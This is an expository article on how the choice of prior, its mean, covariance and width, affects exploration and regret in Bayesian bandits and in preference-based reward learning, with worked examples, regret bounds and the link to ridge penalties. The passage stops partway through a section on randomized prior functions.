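# Prior choice and prior error in Bayesian exploration for learning reward functions

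## Learning a reward function while acting on it

A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent might take, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Often nobody can write the function down beforehand, so the agent has to learn it from evidence. For example, a website's operator does not know which banner will draw clicks, and a person training a robot arm may recognise good handling without being able to score it. In the Bayesian approach, the agent starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions, called the prior, and revises it as evidence arrives. The agent acts on its beliefs while it is still forming them, unlike in most statistical problems of this kind, so the prior influences which evidence it sees.

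### The linear-Gaussian setting

Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several levers with unknown payouts and can learn about a lever only by pulling it. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, study a version with enough structure for exact calculation. It runs for T rounds. In round t the agent picks one action from a menu, and a list of d numbers, the features x_t, describes that action. For a service that recommends articles, the features might be length, age and topic. The agent then sees a reward

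y_t = θ*·x_t + noise.

The d numbers in θ* are the true reward parameters, which set how much reward each unit of each feature adds. The dot product multiplies every feature by its parameter and adds the results. The noise is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². The agent sees only the reward of the action it took.

Unrelated actions are a special case in which each action's feature vector has a 1 in its own slot and zeros elsewhere, so θ* is a list of mean rewards. When actions share features, trying one gives information about others. For example, an agent that has learned how much readers value short articles knows something about every short article it could recommend, including those it has never recommended.

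The prior in this setting is Gaussian. Its mean μ0 is the agent's initial best guess at θ*, and its covariance Σ0 describes how far off that guess might be and which errors tend to go together. The likelihood is the probability of the observed reward under a candidate value of θ. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the product to sum to one. For example, suppose an action gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the agent thinks the chance of a 1 is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. After the agent observes a single 1, the posterior puts 80% probability on the higher value. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior is also Gaussian, and its mean μ_t and covariance Σ_t have closed forms.

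### Three ways to choose an action

A posterior describes what the agent believes, but the agent also needs a rule for choosing actions. An example in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the choice of rule matters. Each of three actions gives a reward of 1 or 0, with unknown probabilities. The agent began with a uniform prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It has since tried actions 1 and 2 a thousand times each, for total rewards of 600 and 400, and action 3 only five times, for a total reward of 2.

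The greedy rule takes the action with the highest posterior mean reward, which is action 1 at about 0.6. After a thousand trials of action 1, further trials will hardly change this estimate, so the agent will probably keep choosing action 1 indefinitely.

Thompson sampling draws one θ at random from the posterior and takes the action that is best for that draw. In the example, it picks action 1 with probability 0.82, action 3 with probability 0.18, and action 2 almost never. These are also the posterior probabilities that each action is best, which is why some papers call the method probability matching. Russo and colleagues warn against confusing the draw, which is a plausible success rate, with a plausible next reward.

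An upper confidence bound rule scores each action by the highest mean reward that is still plausible and takes the top score. If "plausible" means within two posterior standard deviations of the mean, action 1 scores about 0.63 and action 3 about 0.78, so the agent tries action 3. For the linear-Gaussian case Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, write the score as

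μ_t·x + β log(t) √(xᵀΣ_t x).

The square root is the posterior standard deviation of the action's mean reward, and the designer sets the constant β. The log(t) factor grows slowly but without limit, so the agent eventually retries an action it has neglected.

*On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (Thompson, 1933) introduced the sampling rule. Thompson asked how a small amount of data might guide an action that cannot wait for more.

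### Why the data depend on the beliefs

In ordinary Bayesian estimation, the data do not depend on the statistician's beliefs, and if they cover all the features, a poor prior loses its influence as they accumulate. This is not guaranteed for a learning agent, because it uses its current beliefs to choose actions, and those actions determine the observations from which it updates its beliefs. If the agent never takes a particular action, and its other actions provide no information about that one, its estimate of the action's value stays where the prior set it.

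Bayes' rule remains correct even though the agent chooses its own data. The agent picks x_t based on past data, without access to θ*, so the probability of that pick given that data is the same under every candidate θ and cancels out of the update. The posterior accurately summarizes the evidence given the prior, but the agent may lack evidence exactly where the prior is wrong.

The simulations of Russo and colleagues show that the greedy rule can get stuck even when the prior favours no action. They gave three actions success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, started the agent from a uniform prior and ran each rule ten thousand times for a thousand rounds. Suppose the greedy agent tries the worst action first and gets two successes. Its estimate for that action is now 0.75, while the other two remain at 0.5, the mean of the uniform prior. Further trials pull the estimate towards the true rate of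 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the agent keeps choosing the worst action and grows more confident in its estimate. In the simulations, Thompson sampling settled on the best action in the overwhelming majority of runs.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives a general account of such traps. Its greedy rule has no prior: it fits a reward function to past data by least squares and takes the best action under the fit. The paper defines a decoy as a false reward function whose best action is actually inferior, but which predicts that action's mean reward correctly. An agent that believes the decoy keeps taking that action and seeing the rewards it predicted, so the data never contradict its belief. Almost every linear bandit problem has a decoy. The paper proves that when a decoy exists, the greedy rule with one initial sample per action has a positive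 probability of staying on it forever, though this probability may be very small. For a finite list of candidate reward functions, it proves that the probability is at least exp(−cK/Γ²), where c is a constant, K is the number of actions and Γ is the smallest non-zero gap between the decoy's prediction for any action and another candidate's prediction for the same action. This lower bound falls exponentially as actions are added, and faster still as the gap narrows.

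The greedy rule can fall into this trap only when trying one action reveals too little about the rewards of the others. If there are two actions and the agent knows the sum of their mean rewards, learning one mean reveals the other, and the greedy rule succeeds. It can also succeed when circumstances outside the agent's control vary enough from round to round to expose the agent to a wide range of situations.

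How long a mistaken belief lasts depends on both the prior and the rule for choosing actions. For example, suppose an agent can choose between two unrelated actions, A and B. A has a mean reward of 0.5, which the agent knows exactly. B has a mean reward of 0.8, but the agent's prior for B is Gaussian with mean 0.2. The agent's belief about B cannot change until it tries B, so the time until it first does so can be calculated from the prior's standard deviation. The table uses β = 1 for the upper confidence bound rule.

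| Rule | Prior standard deviation 0.1 | Prior standard deviation 0.05 | Prior standard deviation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | never | never | never |
| Thompson sampling | after about 740 rounds on average | after about a billion rounds on average | never |
| Upper confidence bound | round 21 | round 404 | never |

With a standard deviation of 0.1, Thompson sampling picks B only when a draw for B lands at least three standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once in 740 draws. Halving the standard deviation raises the threshold to six standard deviations, which a draw reaches about once in a billion times. The upper confidence bound rule does better here because its bonus for B keeps growing while B goes untried. None of the three rules helps an agent whose prior leaves no uncertainty at all. Even after the agent tries B, one noisy reward may not be enough to overturn a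 confident belief.

### Regret, averaged and on the actual problem

Researchers score such agents by regret, the reward lost against always taking the best action:

Regret(T, θ*) = the sum over rounds 1 to T of E[max_x θ*·x − θ*·x_t].

The formula compares mean rewards, so an unlucky noise draw does not count as a mistake. Only an outside observer who knows θ* can compute the regret. In the example above, an agent that always takes A loses 0.3 a round, or 300 over a thousand rounds. Regret that keeps growing in proportion to T means the agent has stopped improving. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

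The expression above is fixed-truth regret, which is defined for one particular θ*, whatever the agent believed beforehand. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, call it frequentist regret and distinguish it from Bayesian regret, which averages the same quantity over values of θ* drawn from a prior. Nearly all theoretical work uses the agent's own prior for this average.

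Regret on a particular problem can differ from average regret under the prior, even when the prior is reasonable. Russo and colleagues measured regret per round for three actions with success rates fixed at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then with new rates drawn from the uniform prior for each run. Early regret was lower on the fixed problem because its success rates are closer together than three random draws usually are, so a wrong pick loses less reward. Later regret was higher because actions with similar success rates take longer to tell apart.

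Thompson sampling's average loss over the prior sometimes equals its worst-case loss. Russo and Van Roy describe a case in which θ* is equally likely to point in any direction, its length is known, and the available actions fill a ball around the origin. The problem is symmetric, so Thompson sampling loses the same amount whichever direction is true.

The gap is most extreme under a point-mass prior, which puts all its probability on a single value of θ. In the earlier example, actions A and B have true mean rewards of 0.5 and 0.8. If the agent is certain that the means are 0.5 and 0.2, every Thompson draw is (0.5, 0.2), so it takes A in every round. Its Bayesian regret is zero for any T, because Bayesian regret is computed with true values drawn from the prior, and under this prior A is always the best action. On the actual problem, the agent loses 0.3 in every round.

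No observation can shift the agent's belief, because Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability of zero by the likelihood and gets zero. The observations are also consistent with the belief. The rewards from A average 0.5, exactly as the agent expected, so the agent's values form a decoy in the sense of Slivkins and colleagues. An observer who saw only the agent's beliefs and its record of rewards would find nothing wrong.

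Liu and Li make the same point about the zero and conclude that Bayesian regret, by construction, takes the prior to be correct. Bayesian regret is still informative. If an agent's Bayesian regret is 50, Markov's inequality implies that the truths on which it would lose 500 or more have a combined prior probability of at most one tenth. A low Bayesian regret therefore limits the agent's losses across most of what it considered likely, but not when the truth is something it considered nearly impossible, as happens when the prior is wrong.

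### When a person's choice is the evidence

So far, we have assumed that the agent sees a number after each action. That number may not exist when the reward function is meant to capture what a person wants. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) argues that people cannot reliably score a robot's action. They find it easier to say which of two actions they prefer.

The usual link between such a choice and the reward parameters is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability that a person prefers option 1 to option 2 a logistic function of the difference in reward:

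P(option 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ*·x1 − θ*·x2))).

When two options have equal value, the person picks each half the time. If B is worth 0.8 to the person and A is worth 0.5, the person picks B about 57% of the time, and a difference ten times as large raises that to about 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them. Multiplying every reward by a constant does change them, because larger parameters describe a person who answers more consistently.

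Bayes' rule works as before, with this probability as the likelihood, although the posterior is no longer exactly Gaussian. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) apply this method to robots whose reward is a weighted sum of features, the same linear form as θ·x. Each option is a whole trajectory, such as a car's path as it merges into traffic, and x is the sum of the features along it. The robot shows two or more trajectories, the person picks one, and the robot updates its belief about the weights. Each answer provides little information, at most one bit when there are two options.

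A robot loses no reward by showing someone a bad trajectory, as it would by driving that trajectory in traffic, but each question takes up the person's time. Regret over the rounds of questioning is therefore the wrong measure. The aim is to learn θ* with few questions and collect the reward afterwards.

Rules built for earning while learning can do badly at this. Russo and colleagues give an example with k ordinary actions, exactly one of which pays 1 while the rest pay nothing, and with every action equally likely to be the winner. An extra action pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the winner's number, so one trial of it settles the matter. But it never pays more than a half, hence it is never the best action under any θ, and Thompson sampling never takes it. With k = 100 the agent works through the ordinary actions instead, needing about 50 trials on average. (The greedy rule would get this one right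 by accident, because the extra action happens to have the highest expected payout at the start.)

An agent that asks questions only to learn can choose them by information gain, the expected drop in its uncertainty about θ. Bıyık and colleagues show that this equals the agent's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's true weights. Suppose a car believes that its passenger's preferred merging speed lies anywhere between 20 and 30 miles an hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better splits the range in half, so the car cannot predict the reply. But the passenger does not notice the difference, so the reply would be close to a coin toss even if the car knew the true weights, and it teaches the car almost nothing. A question yields nearly a full bit when half of the plausible weights clearly favour one option and half clearly favour the other.

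How much of θ* is worth learning depends on the goal. *APReL* (2021) presents a software library for this kind of questioning. Its methods include information gain, Thompson sampling, and a regret-based method for cases where the goal is to find the best behaviour rather than the full reward function. If every plausible θ ranks B above A, an agent with only those two options can stop learning, even if it is unsure how much better B is.

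The prior still matters when an agent chooses questions by information gain instead of expected reward. The agent calculates expected information gain under its current belief, so which questions seem worthwhile depends on that belief. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a cost and show that the agent should stop when every question's expected gain is less than its cost. An agent with a point-mass prior expects to learn nothing from any answer, so under this rule it asks no questions if they all have a cost.

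## What the prior mean and covariance do

The mean μ0 of a Gaussian prior determines which action looks best to a learning agent before any data arrive. The covariance Σ0 determines how much evidence the agent needs to change an estimate, and how much its other estimates change with it.

### The Gaussian update

The update is simplest to write in terms of precision, the inverse of a variance or covariance. After t rounds with features x_1, …, x_t and rewards y_1, …, y_t, the posterior covariance Σ_t and mean μ_t satisfy

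Σ_t⁻¹ = Σ0⁻¹ + (x_1x_1ᵀ + … + x_tx_tᵀ)/σ²

μ_t = Σ_t [Σ0⁻¹μ0 + (x_1y_1 + … + x_ty_t)/σ²].

These formulas hold because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function whose curvature is the precision. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds their logarithms, so their precisions add too.

In the first formula, each round contributes xxᵀ/σ², which raises the precision only along the direction of the action the agent took. If x has a 1 in its third slot and zeros elsewhere, the third parameter gains 1/σ² of precision and the other entries of the matrix stay as they were. The second formula is a weighted average of the prior mean and the data, with each weighted by its precision. (The same estimate solves a least-squares problem with a ridge penalty for moving away from μ0.)

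The rewards appear only in the formula for the posterior mean. The posterior covariance depends on which actions the agent took, and it shrinks by the same amount whether the rewards were expected or surprising. Liu, Devraj and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning*, treat this as a source of robustness. Even if the real rewards are not Gaussian, the agent's uncertainty falls as it gathers data, which keeps it from exploring far too much. The drawback is that even a reward the agent considered nearly impossible does not make it less confident.

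### The prior as a number of observations

For a single unrelated action the update reduces to arithmetic. Suppose the prior on the action's mean reward is Gaussian with mean m and variance τ², and the agent has seen n rewards that average ȳ. Then

posterior mean = (k·m + n·ȳ)/(k + n)

posterior variance = σ²/(k + n), where k = σ²/τ².

Srivastava, Reverdy and Leonard (2015), in *Correlated Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, write the update so that a prior with mean m has the same effect as k earlier rewards that averaged m, where k is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. If the prior standard deviation equals that of the noise, the prior counts as one observation. If it is half as large, the prior counts as four.

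The number of observations a prior is equivalent to depends on the noise as well as on the prior. A prior standard deviation of 0.2 is equivalent to 25 observations when the noise variance is 1, but only a quarter of an observation when the noise variance is 0.01. A designer who picks τ without considering σ therefore does not know how much data it will take to outweigh the prior.

The count also gives a practical way to choose a prior. Russo and colleagues describe a commuter who knows the length of every road but not how long each one usually takes to drive. She can set each road's expected travel time in proportion to its length. To set the variance, she could estimate how many actual trips would be as informative as that guess.

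### A worked example

An agent again chooses between A, which it knows pays 0.5 on average, and an uncertain option B. This time B's true mean reward is 1.0, the noise variance is 1, and the agent's prior on B's mean reward has mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The prior mean is too low for every τ, but the agent is more confident in it when τ is smaller.

In round one, Thompson sampling chooses B if its draw for B exceeds 0.5. This threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the prior mean when τ = 0.2, 0.5 standard deviations above it when τ = 1, and 0.05 when τ = 10.

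| Prior standard deviation τ | Observations the prior counts as | Chance of trying B in round 1 | Average round of first trial | Rewards of exactly 1 needed for B's mean to reach A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.006 | 161 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 2 | 1 |

With τ = 0.2, the agent loses 0.5 in each of the roughly 160 rounds before it first tries B, for a total of about 80. The prior has the same effect as 25 earlier rewards of 0, so B's estimated mean reaches A's mean of 0.5 after 25 real rewards averaging 1.

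Those 25 trials come slowly at first. Suppose every reward from B is exactly 1. After the first trial, B's mean is 1/26, or about 0.04, and the chance of trying B again is only 0.009 a round. That chance rises to 0.10 after ten trials and to one half after 25. The expected waits for the 25 trials add up to about 600 rounds, with a regret of about 290. With noisy rewards the average wait is longer, because a low early reward delays the next trial more than a high one speeds it up.

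Even a reward of 10 on the first trial of B would raise B's mean only to 10/26, or 0.38, which is still below A's. The posterior standard deviation would be 0.196, the same as after a reward of 1.

The greedy rule, as before, never tries B, however wide the prior.

Srivastava and colleagues analyse an upper confidence bound rule that scores each action by a high quantile of its posterior. The quantile in round t is 1 − 1/(c·t^a), where the designer sets c and a. They bound the number of times the agent picks an inferior action. When the prior mean is too low for the best action, the bound contains a term that grows exponentially with the squared error in the prior mean divided by the prior variance. A given error therefore raises the bound much more when the prior variance is small. When the prior mean is instead too high for the best action and too low for the others, a small variance lowers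 the bound, and this reduction matters most over short horizons. In the long run, a term that grows with the log of the number of rounds, T, dominates under either kind of prior.

Their theorem also requires the rule's a to exceed (4/3)(1 + k), which is about 35 for the prior with τ = 0.2. An earlier analysis for uninformative priors used a = 1 and c = √(2πe), or about 4.1. With those settings, the rule first tries B in round 39, compared with round 2 when a = 35. The guarantee for a confident prior therefore depends partly on the rule exploring enough to override that prior.

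### An optimistic mean

Now suppose the prior mean for B is 2, so the agent overrates B by as much as it underrated B before. As τ rises from 0.2 to 1 to 10, the chance that Thompson sampling tries B in round one falls from almost 1 to 0.93 to 0.56. The greedy rule takes B in round one in all three cases.

The confident prior is now the best of the three for this problem. With τ = 0.2, the agent's estimate of B is still badly wrong at 1.5 after 25 average rewards, but any estimate above 0.5 leads to the right choice. The wide prior protects a greedy agent less. With τ = 10, the first reward from B almost entirely determines the agent's estimate, and about 30% of the time that reward is so low that the agent returns to A permanently.

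An optimistic prior mean makes the agent lose reward when B is poor. Suppose B's true reward is 0 while the prior mean is still 2. With τ = 0.2, a greedy agent takes B about 75 times before its estimate falls to 0.5, and loses about 38 units of reward. With τ = 1 it needs about three trials, and with τ = 10 only one.

This prior mean is off by 2, twice the error of the pessimistic prior, yet the loss is far smaller. An agent that overrates B takes it and sees rewards that correct the estimate, whereas one that underrates B rarely sees a reward from it. Srivastava and colleagues' bound has a similar asymmetry. Overrating a poor action also adds an exponential term, but its exponent is divided by a quantity that grows with log T.

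### Correlated beliefs

So far the agent's belief about B has changed only when it tried B. The off-diagonal entries of Σ0 link the errors in different estimates, so the agent can also learn about B by trying something else.

Suppose that A's mean reward is now uncertain too. Both options have prior variance 1, their correlation is 0.9 and the noise variance is 1. The agent takes A once and receives a reward 1 above what it expected. Its estimate of A rises by 0.5, because the prior and the reward each count as one observation. Its estimate of B rises by

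0.9/(1 + 1) = 0.45,

and B's variance falls from 1 to

1 − 0.9²/(1 + 1) = 0.595,

although the agent has not tried B. In general, the estimate of B moves by the surprise in A's reward multiplied by Cov(A, B)/(Var(A) + σ²), and B's variance falls by Cov(A, B)²/(Var(A) + σ²). There is a limit to what A can reveal. However often the agent takes A, B's variance stays above 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and only trials of B can reduce it further.

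The covariance between the mean rewards of actions x and x′ is xᵀΣ0x′, so actions that share features, like the short articles mentioned earlier, have correlated rewards even if Σ0 is diagonal.

Correct correlations can greatly reduce exploration. Srivastava and colleagues give their agent an initial phase in which it repeatedly takes the action with the largest variance, until every variance is below a threshold. With no information about correlations, it has to take every action once. If the actions fall into separate clusters and are almost perfectly correlated within each, one trial per cluster is enough. A service with a hundred articles on five topics would then need five trials instead of a hundred.

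*Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) suggests that people may have this kind of advantage in such tasks because experience has taught them how options relate. It proves that if the assumed correlations match the environment, the agent performs at least as well as the guarantee for an uncorrelated prior. In some cases, regret grows more slowly than log T.

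Noise can be correlated too, and an agent that ignores this also does worse. Russo and colleagues simulated a commuter who chooses among 184,756 routes through a network of roads. On each trip, one random factor affected travel times everywhere, as weather does, and two others each affected half the network. They compared two agents that used Thompson sampling with the same prior on each road's mean travel time. One modelled the shared factors, while the other treated the delay on each road as independent. The first had substantially lower regret because it could distinguish a road that is usually slow from one that a shared factor had slowed on a particular trip.

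If the prior falsely correlates two actions, the agent can draw wrong conclusions about one from accurate evidence about the other. Suppose A and B are unrelated, but the agent's prior gives them a correlation of 0.9, with means of 0 and variances of 1. A third option always gives a reward of 0.5, while the true mean reward is −1 for A and 1 for B. Before any data, a draw for B exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.31. After a single reward of −1 from A, that probability is 0.11. If the agent instead starts with a log of twenty rewards from A that average −1, its mean for B falls to −0.86, its variance for B falls to 0.23, and the probability falls to about 0.002.

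The agent is now confident and pessimistic about B without having seen any reward from it, even though its prior was neither. Its belief about B now carries the weight of about 4.4 observations, up from one at the start. Srivastava and colleagues find that wrongly assuming strong correlation across many actions can lead an agent to choose inferior actions far more often than the classical logarithmic lower bound would suggest. Checking the diagonal of Σ0 is therefore not enough to tell whether a prior is cautious.

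### What a wide prior costs when it is right

The example with A and B makes wide priors look cheap. With many parameters, however, an agent that starts out very uncertain has a lot to learn, and until it has done so its mistakes may be large. Zhu and colleagues calculate this cost for Thompson sampling in the linear-Gaussian setting, in a paper from January 2026 that they revised in July. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that Bayesian regret is at most

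σd√T + dr√Tr(Σ0).

Here r is the length of the longest action vector. The trace Tr(Σ0) is the sum of the prior variances, which equals the expected squared distance between θ* and the prior mean. The first term is the long-run loss from learning from noisy rewards. The second is a start-up loss that does not grow with T, apart from logarithms. Its size reflects the roughly r√Tr(Σ0) that a very bad action loses in a round and the d directions the agent has to explore.

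Zhu and colleagues compare their bound with a 2020 bound by Kalkanli and Özgür, which is of order d√(T(σ² + r²Tr(Σ0))), up to logarithms. In the older bound, the prior's width multiplies the long-run regret, so an agent's initial uncertainty seemed to add to its regret for as long as it ran. For example, with ten parameters, prior standard deviations of 10, r = σ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the new bound is 1,000 + 316, or about 1,300, while the old one is about 31,600, leaving out constants and logarithms.

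The proof has three main steps.

1. If the prior is correct, Thompson sampling's draw and θ* have the same distribution given the data. The reward the agent expects from its chosen action under the draw is therefore equal, on average, to the reward of the truly best action. A round's expected regret is then the average amount by which the draw overestimates the chosen action.

2. With high probability, this overestimate is at most about √d posterior standard deviations of the chosen action's mean reward, up to logarithms. The problem becomes one of adding up these standard deviations over T rounds.

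3. Zhu and colleagues treat rounds differently depending on whether the variance of the chosen action's mean reward is more than twice the noise variance. When it is, a single observation removes much of the uncertainty in that direction, so the total over all such rounds has a limit set by Σ0 alone. This gives the start-up term. The remaining rounds contribute the term that grows with √T, through an argument that earlier proofs already used.

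Zhu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the start-up term when the agent can choose an action of length r in any direction. Each observation gives information about only one direction, so after t rounds the agent still has only its prior for at least d − t directions. If every parameter has prior standard deviation S and T is at least d, any algorithm has Bayesian regret of at least a constant times rSd^1.5, which matches the start-up term.

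The upper and lower bounds do not match exactly for every prior. If one parameter is very uncertain and the agent knows the others almost perfectly, the lower bound is nearly zero while the upper bound stays large. Zhu and colleagues also show that the start-up term can dominate for up to about r²Tr(Σ0)/σ² rounds, which is a thousand rounds in the example with ten parameters.

Saha and Kveton (2023), in *Only Pay for What Is Uncertain*, obtain a related result for unrelated actions whose prior variances and noise variances may differ. Their bound on Bayesian regret is roughly

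√(T log T) × √(sum over actions of σ_i² log(1 + T/k_i)),

where k_i is the number of observations that the prior on action i counts as. An action adds little if its prior is worth many more observations than there are rounds. As the prior variances go to zero the bound goes to zero, and the bound of Zhu and colleagues does the same.

Both results concern Bayesian regret and assume that θ* comes from the agent's prior, so they don't imply that a designer should choose a narrow prior. Zhu and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of their work. Without it, the first step of the proof fails because the draw and θ* no longer have the same distribution.

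For example, under the prior with mean 0 and τ = 0.2, an agent that never tries B has a Bayesian regret of 0.4 over a thousand rounds, but it has a regret of 500 on the actual problem, where B gives a reward of 1.

### When the prior is wider than it should be

The start-up term also gives little information about the effect of a prior that is too wide by mistake. In the theorem, a larger Σ0 means that the agent is less certain and that the true parameters are typically larger, so each wrong action loses more. A designer who exaggerates the uncertainty changes only the agent's belief, not the true parameters or the loss from each wrong action.

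Suppose θ* has length L and the agent's actions fill a ball of radius r. The agent then loses at most 2rL in any round, whatever its prior. A very wide prior makes it spend roughly its first d rounds on nearly random actions, each in a direction it has not yet explored. After one observation in a direction, the posterior standard deviation there is at most about σ/r, however wide the prior was. The agent therefore loses at most about 2rdL in these first rounds, after which the noise determines how fast it learns.

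With ten parameters, each about 1 in size (so L is about 3.2), and r = 1, this reasoning puts the start-up loss at no more than 63. If the designer sets every prior standard deviation to 100, the theorem's start-up term is about 3,200. That would be appropriate if the parameters were around 100 in size, but here it greatly overstates the loss.

In the choice between A and B, a needlessly wide prior does the most harm when B is worse than A. Suppose B's true mean reward and prior mean are both 0, and its observed rewards average exactly 0. Over a thousand rounds, Thompson sampling with τ = 0.2 tries B about five times and loses about 2. With τ = 10 it tries B about 25 times and loses about 12. Raising τ to 100 makes almost no further difference, because at τ = 10 the prior already has only the weight of 0.01 observations. The excess width therefore increases the loss by about 10, compared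 with the loss of about 290 from excess confidence when B was the better option.

Liu and colleagues prove a more general result for rewards that are 0 or 1. Their agent wrongly assumes that both its prior and the noise are Gaussian. Its Bayesian regret, averaged over the true distribution of problems, exceeds a bound that would apply if its assumptions were correct by at most order √T, so the extra loss per round shrinks towards zero.

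The result requires the agent to be optimistic, meaning that its expected value for the best action must stay, on average, at least as high as the true value. Liu and colleagues give conditions that guarantee this for unrelated actions, but a wide prior alone does not meet them. The conditions require an assumed noise variance of at least 3, though the variance of a reward that is 0 or 1 never exceeds 0.25. They also require a high enough prior mean, and the required mean rises with the prior variance. Their full regret bound for Thompson sampling includes a term proportional to the largest prior standard deviation times √T, so it does not show that an arbitrarily wide prior is harmless.

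How wide the prior must be depends on the number of rounds, T. Wager and Xu (2021), in *Diffusion Asymptotics for Sequential Experiments*, study Thompson sampling on fixed problems in which the gap between actions shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the actions stay hard to tell apart as T grows. The prior mean is 0 for every action. If the prior carries as much weight as a fixed fraction of T observations, the agent is too slow to abandon a bad action. As the gap becomes large relative to 1/√T, the agent's regret divided by √T stays above a positive constant, while the best possible regret divided by √T approaches zero. If the fraction shrinks towards zero, Thompson sampling with two actions comes close to the best achievable regret.

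However, the wider prior makes the agent's behaviour erratic. Wager and Xu show that its probability of choosing the better action can swing between very high and very low values, even when the gap between the actions is large. This may not matter to a website that runs thousands of automated tests. It is harder to accept in a single high-stakes experiment, such as a trial of public-health measures, where the people in charge watch the allocation closely and may intervene when it changes sharply.

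## The prior as a penalty in a loss function

Designers often fit a reward function without writing down a prior. They choose the parameters that minimise a loss, such as the sum of squared errors, plus a penalty on large parameter values. In the linear-Gaussian setting, this penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior.

### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Taking the negative logarithm of the prior times the likelihood gives a sum of quadratics:

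−log posterior(θ) = Σ_i (y_i − θ·x_i)²/(2σ²) + ½(θ − μ0)ᵀΣ0⁻¹(θ − μ0) + constant.

The first term measures how badly θ fits the rewards, and the second measures how far θ lies from the prior mean. The θ that minimises the total is therefore the most probable one. A Gaussian peaks at its mean, so this θ is also the posterior mean μ_t from the Gaussian update.

If the prior gives every parameter the same variance τ² and no correlations, multiplying by 2σ² leaves

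Σ_i (y_i − θ·x_i)² + λ|θ − μ0|², with λ = σ²/τ².

With μ0 = 0, this is ridge regression, a standard way to reduce overfitting. For unrelated actions, the prior counts as λ observations of each action. A designer who sets λ = 25 because it worked well on another dataset has given the agent 25 imaginary rewards of zero for each action.

Software often minimises the average squared error instead of the sum. The designer then has to divide the penalty by the number of observations, n, too, as in *Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles* (Pearce, Zaki and Neely, 2018). If the penalty instead keeps a fixed weight, such as 0.1, it is equivalent to a prior worth 0.1n observations, so the prior's weight grows in proportion to the data. For a single action and a prior mean of 0, the estimate then settles at about 91% of the true mean reward, however long the agent runs.

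Shrinking parameters towards zero makes an assumption about rewards, and whether that assumption is cautious or optimistic depends on where the designer placed the zero of the reward scale. In the earlier example, the agent knows that A's reward is 0.5 and holds a prior on B with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, when B's true reward is 1. Thompson sampling took about 160 rounds to try B, and the greedy rule never did. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes A's reward to −1.5 and B's to −1, but leaves the best action and the loss from missing it unchanged. With the same penalty, both rules now take B at once and keep taking it, because a prior mean of 0 has become optimistic.

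The units of the features also affect the prior that a penalty implies for rewards. With λ = 1 and σ² = 1, each parameter has a prior standard deviation of 1. If a service measures the length of articles in thousands of words, the contribution of length to the reward of a 2,000-word article has a prior standard deviation of 2. If it measures length in words, the same penalty implies a standard deviation of 2,000.

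### Why the minimiser alone does not explore

The minimum of the loss gives the agent's best estimate, and the curvature gives its uncertainty. The curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) is Σ_t⁻¹, so a more sharply curved loss means a more confident posterior. A program that returns only the minimum discards the uncertainty. An agent that acts on that minimum follows the greedy rule, and changing the penalty's weight or centre changes only where it gets stuck.

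The same problem arises when actions affect later rewards. Agents for such tasks often learn a value function, which gives the total future reward expected after an action in a given situation. The usual remedy for a greedy agent is to take a random action now and then. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* that the agent then keeps trying actions it already knows to be bad, and that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of situations.

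They instead draw one plausible value function at random and act greedily on it for a whole episode. This lets the agent give up reward for several steps to reach a situation it knows little about, which they call deep exploration. For problems small enough to list every situation in a table, they prove that Bayesian regret is at most of order H√(H·L·s·a), up to logarithms, for L episodes of H steps with s situations and a actions. A known lower bound is smaller by a factor of √H, but it is for the worst problem rather than an average over problems, as theirs is.

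### Exploring by perturbing the loss

To act on a random plausible function, the agent needs a way to draw one. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that an optimiser can do it in the linear-Gaussian setting:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every observed reward.
2. Replace the prior mean μ0 in the penalty with a random draw from N(μ0, Σ0).
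3. Minimise the resulting loss.

The minimiser is an exact draw from the posterior. To see why, take one parameter with a single observation y = 1, where σ² = τ² = 1 and μ0 = 0. Call the noise z and the draw from the prior m. The perturbed loss is

½(1 + z − θ)² + ½(θ − m)²,

and setting its derivative to zero gives θ = (1 + z + m)/2. Since z and m are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, θ is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The Gaussian update gives the same mean and variance, since the prior counts as one observation here.

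The general proof has the same form. The minimiser is Σ_t(Σ0⁻¹m + Σ_i x_i(y_i + z_i)/σ²), and its mean is μ_t. The sum in the outer parentheses has covariance Σ0⁻¹ + Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ/σ², which is Σ_t⁻¹, so the minimiser has covariance Σ_tΣ_t⁻¹Σ_t = Σ_t.

Both perturbations are necessary, but at different times. With σ² = τ² = 1 and n observations of a single action, they contribute these amounts to the variance of the draw:

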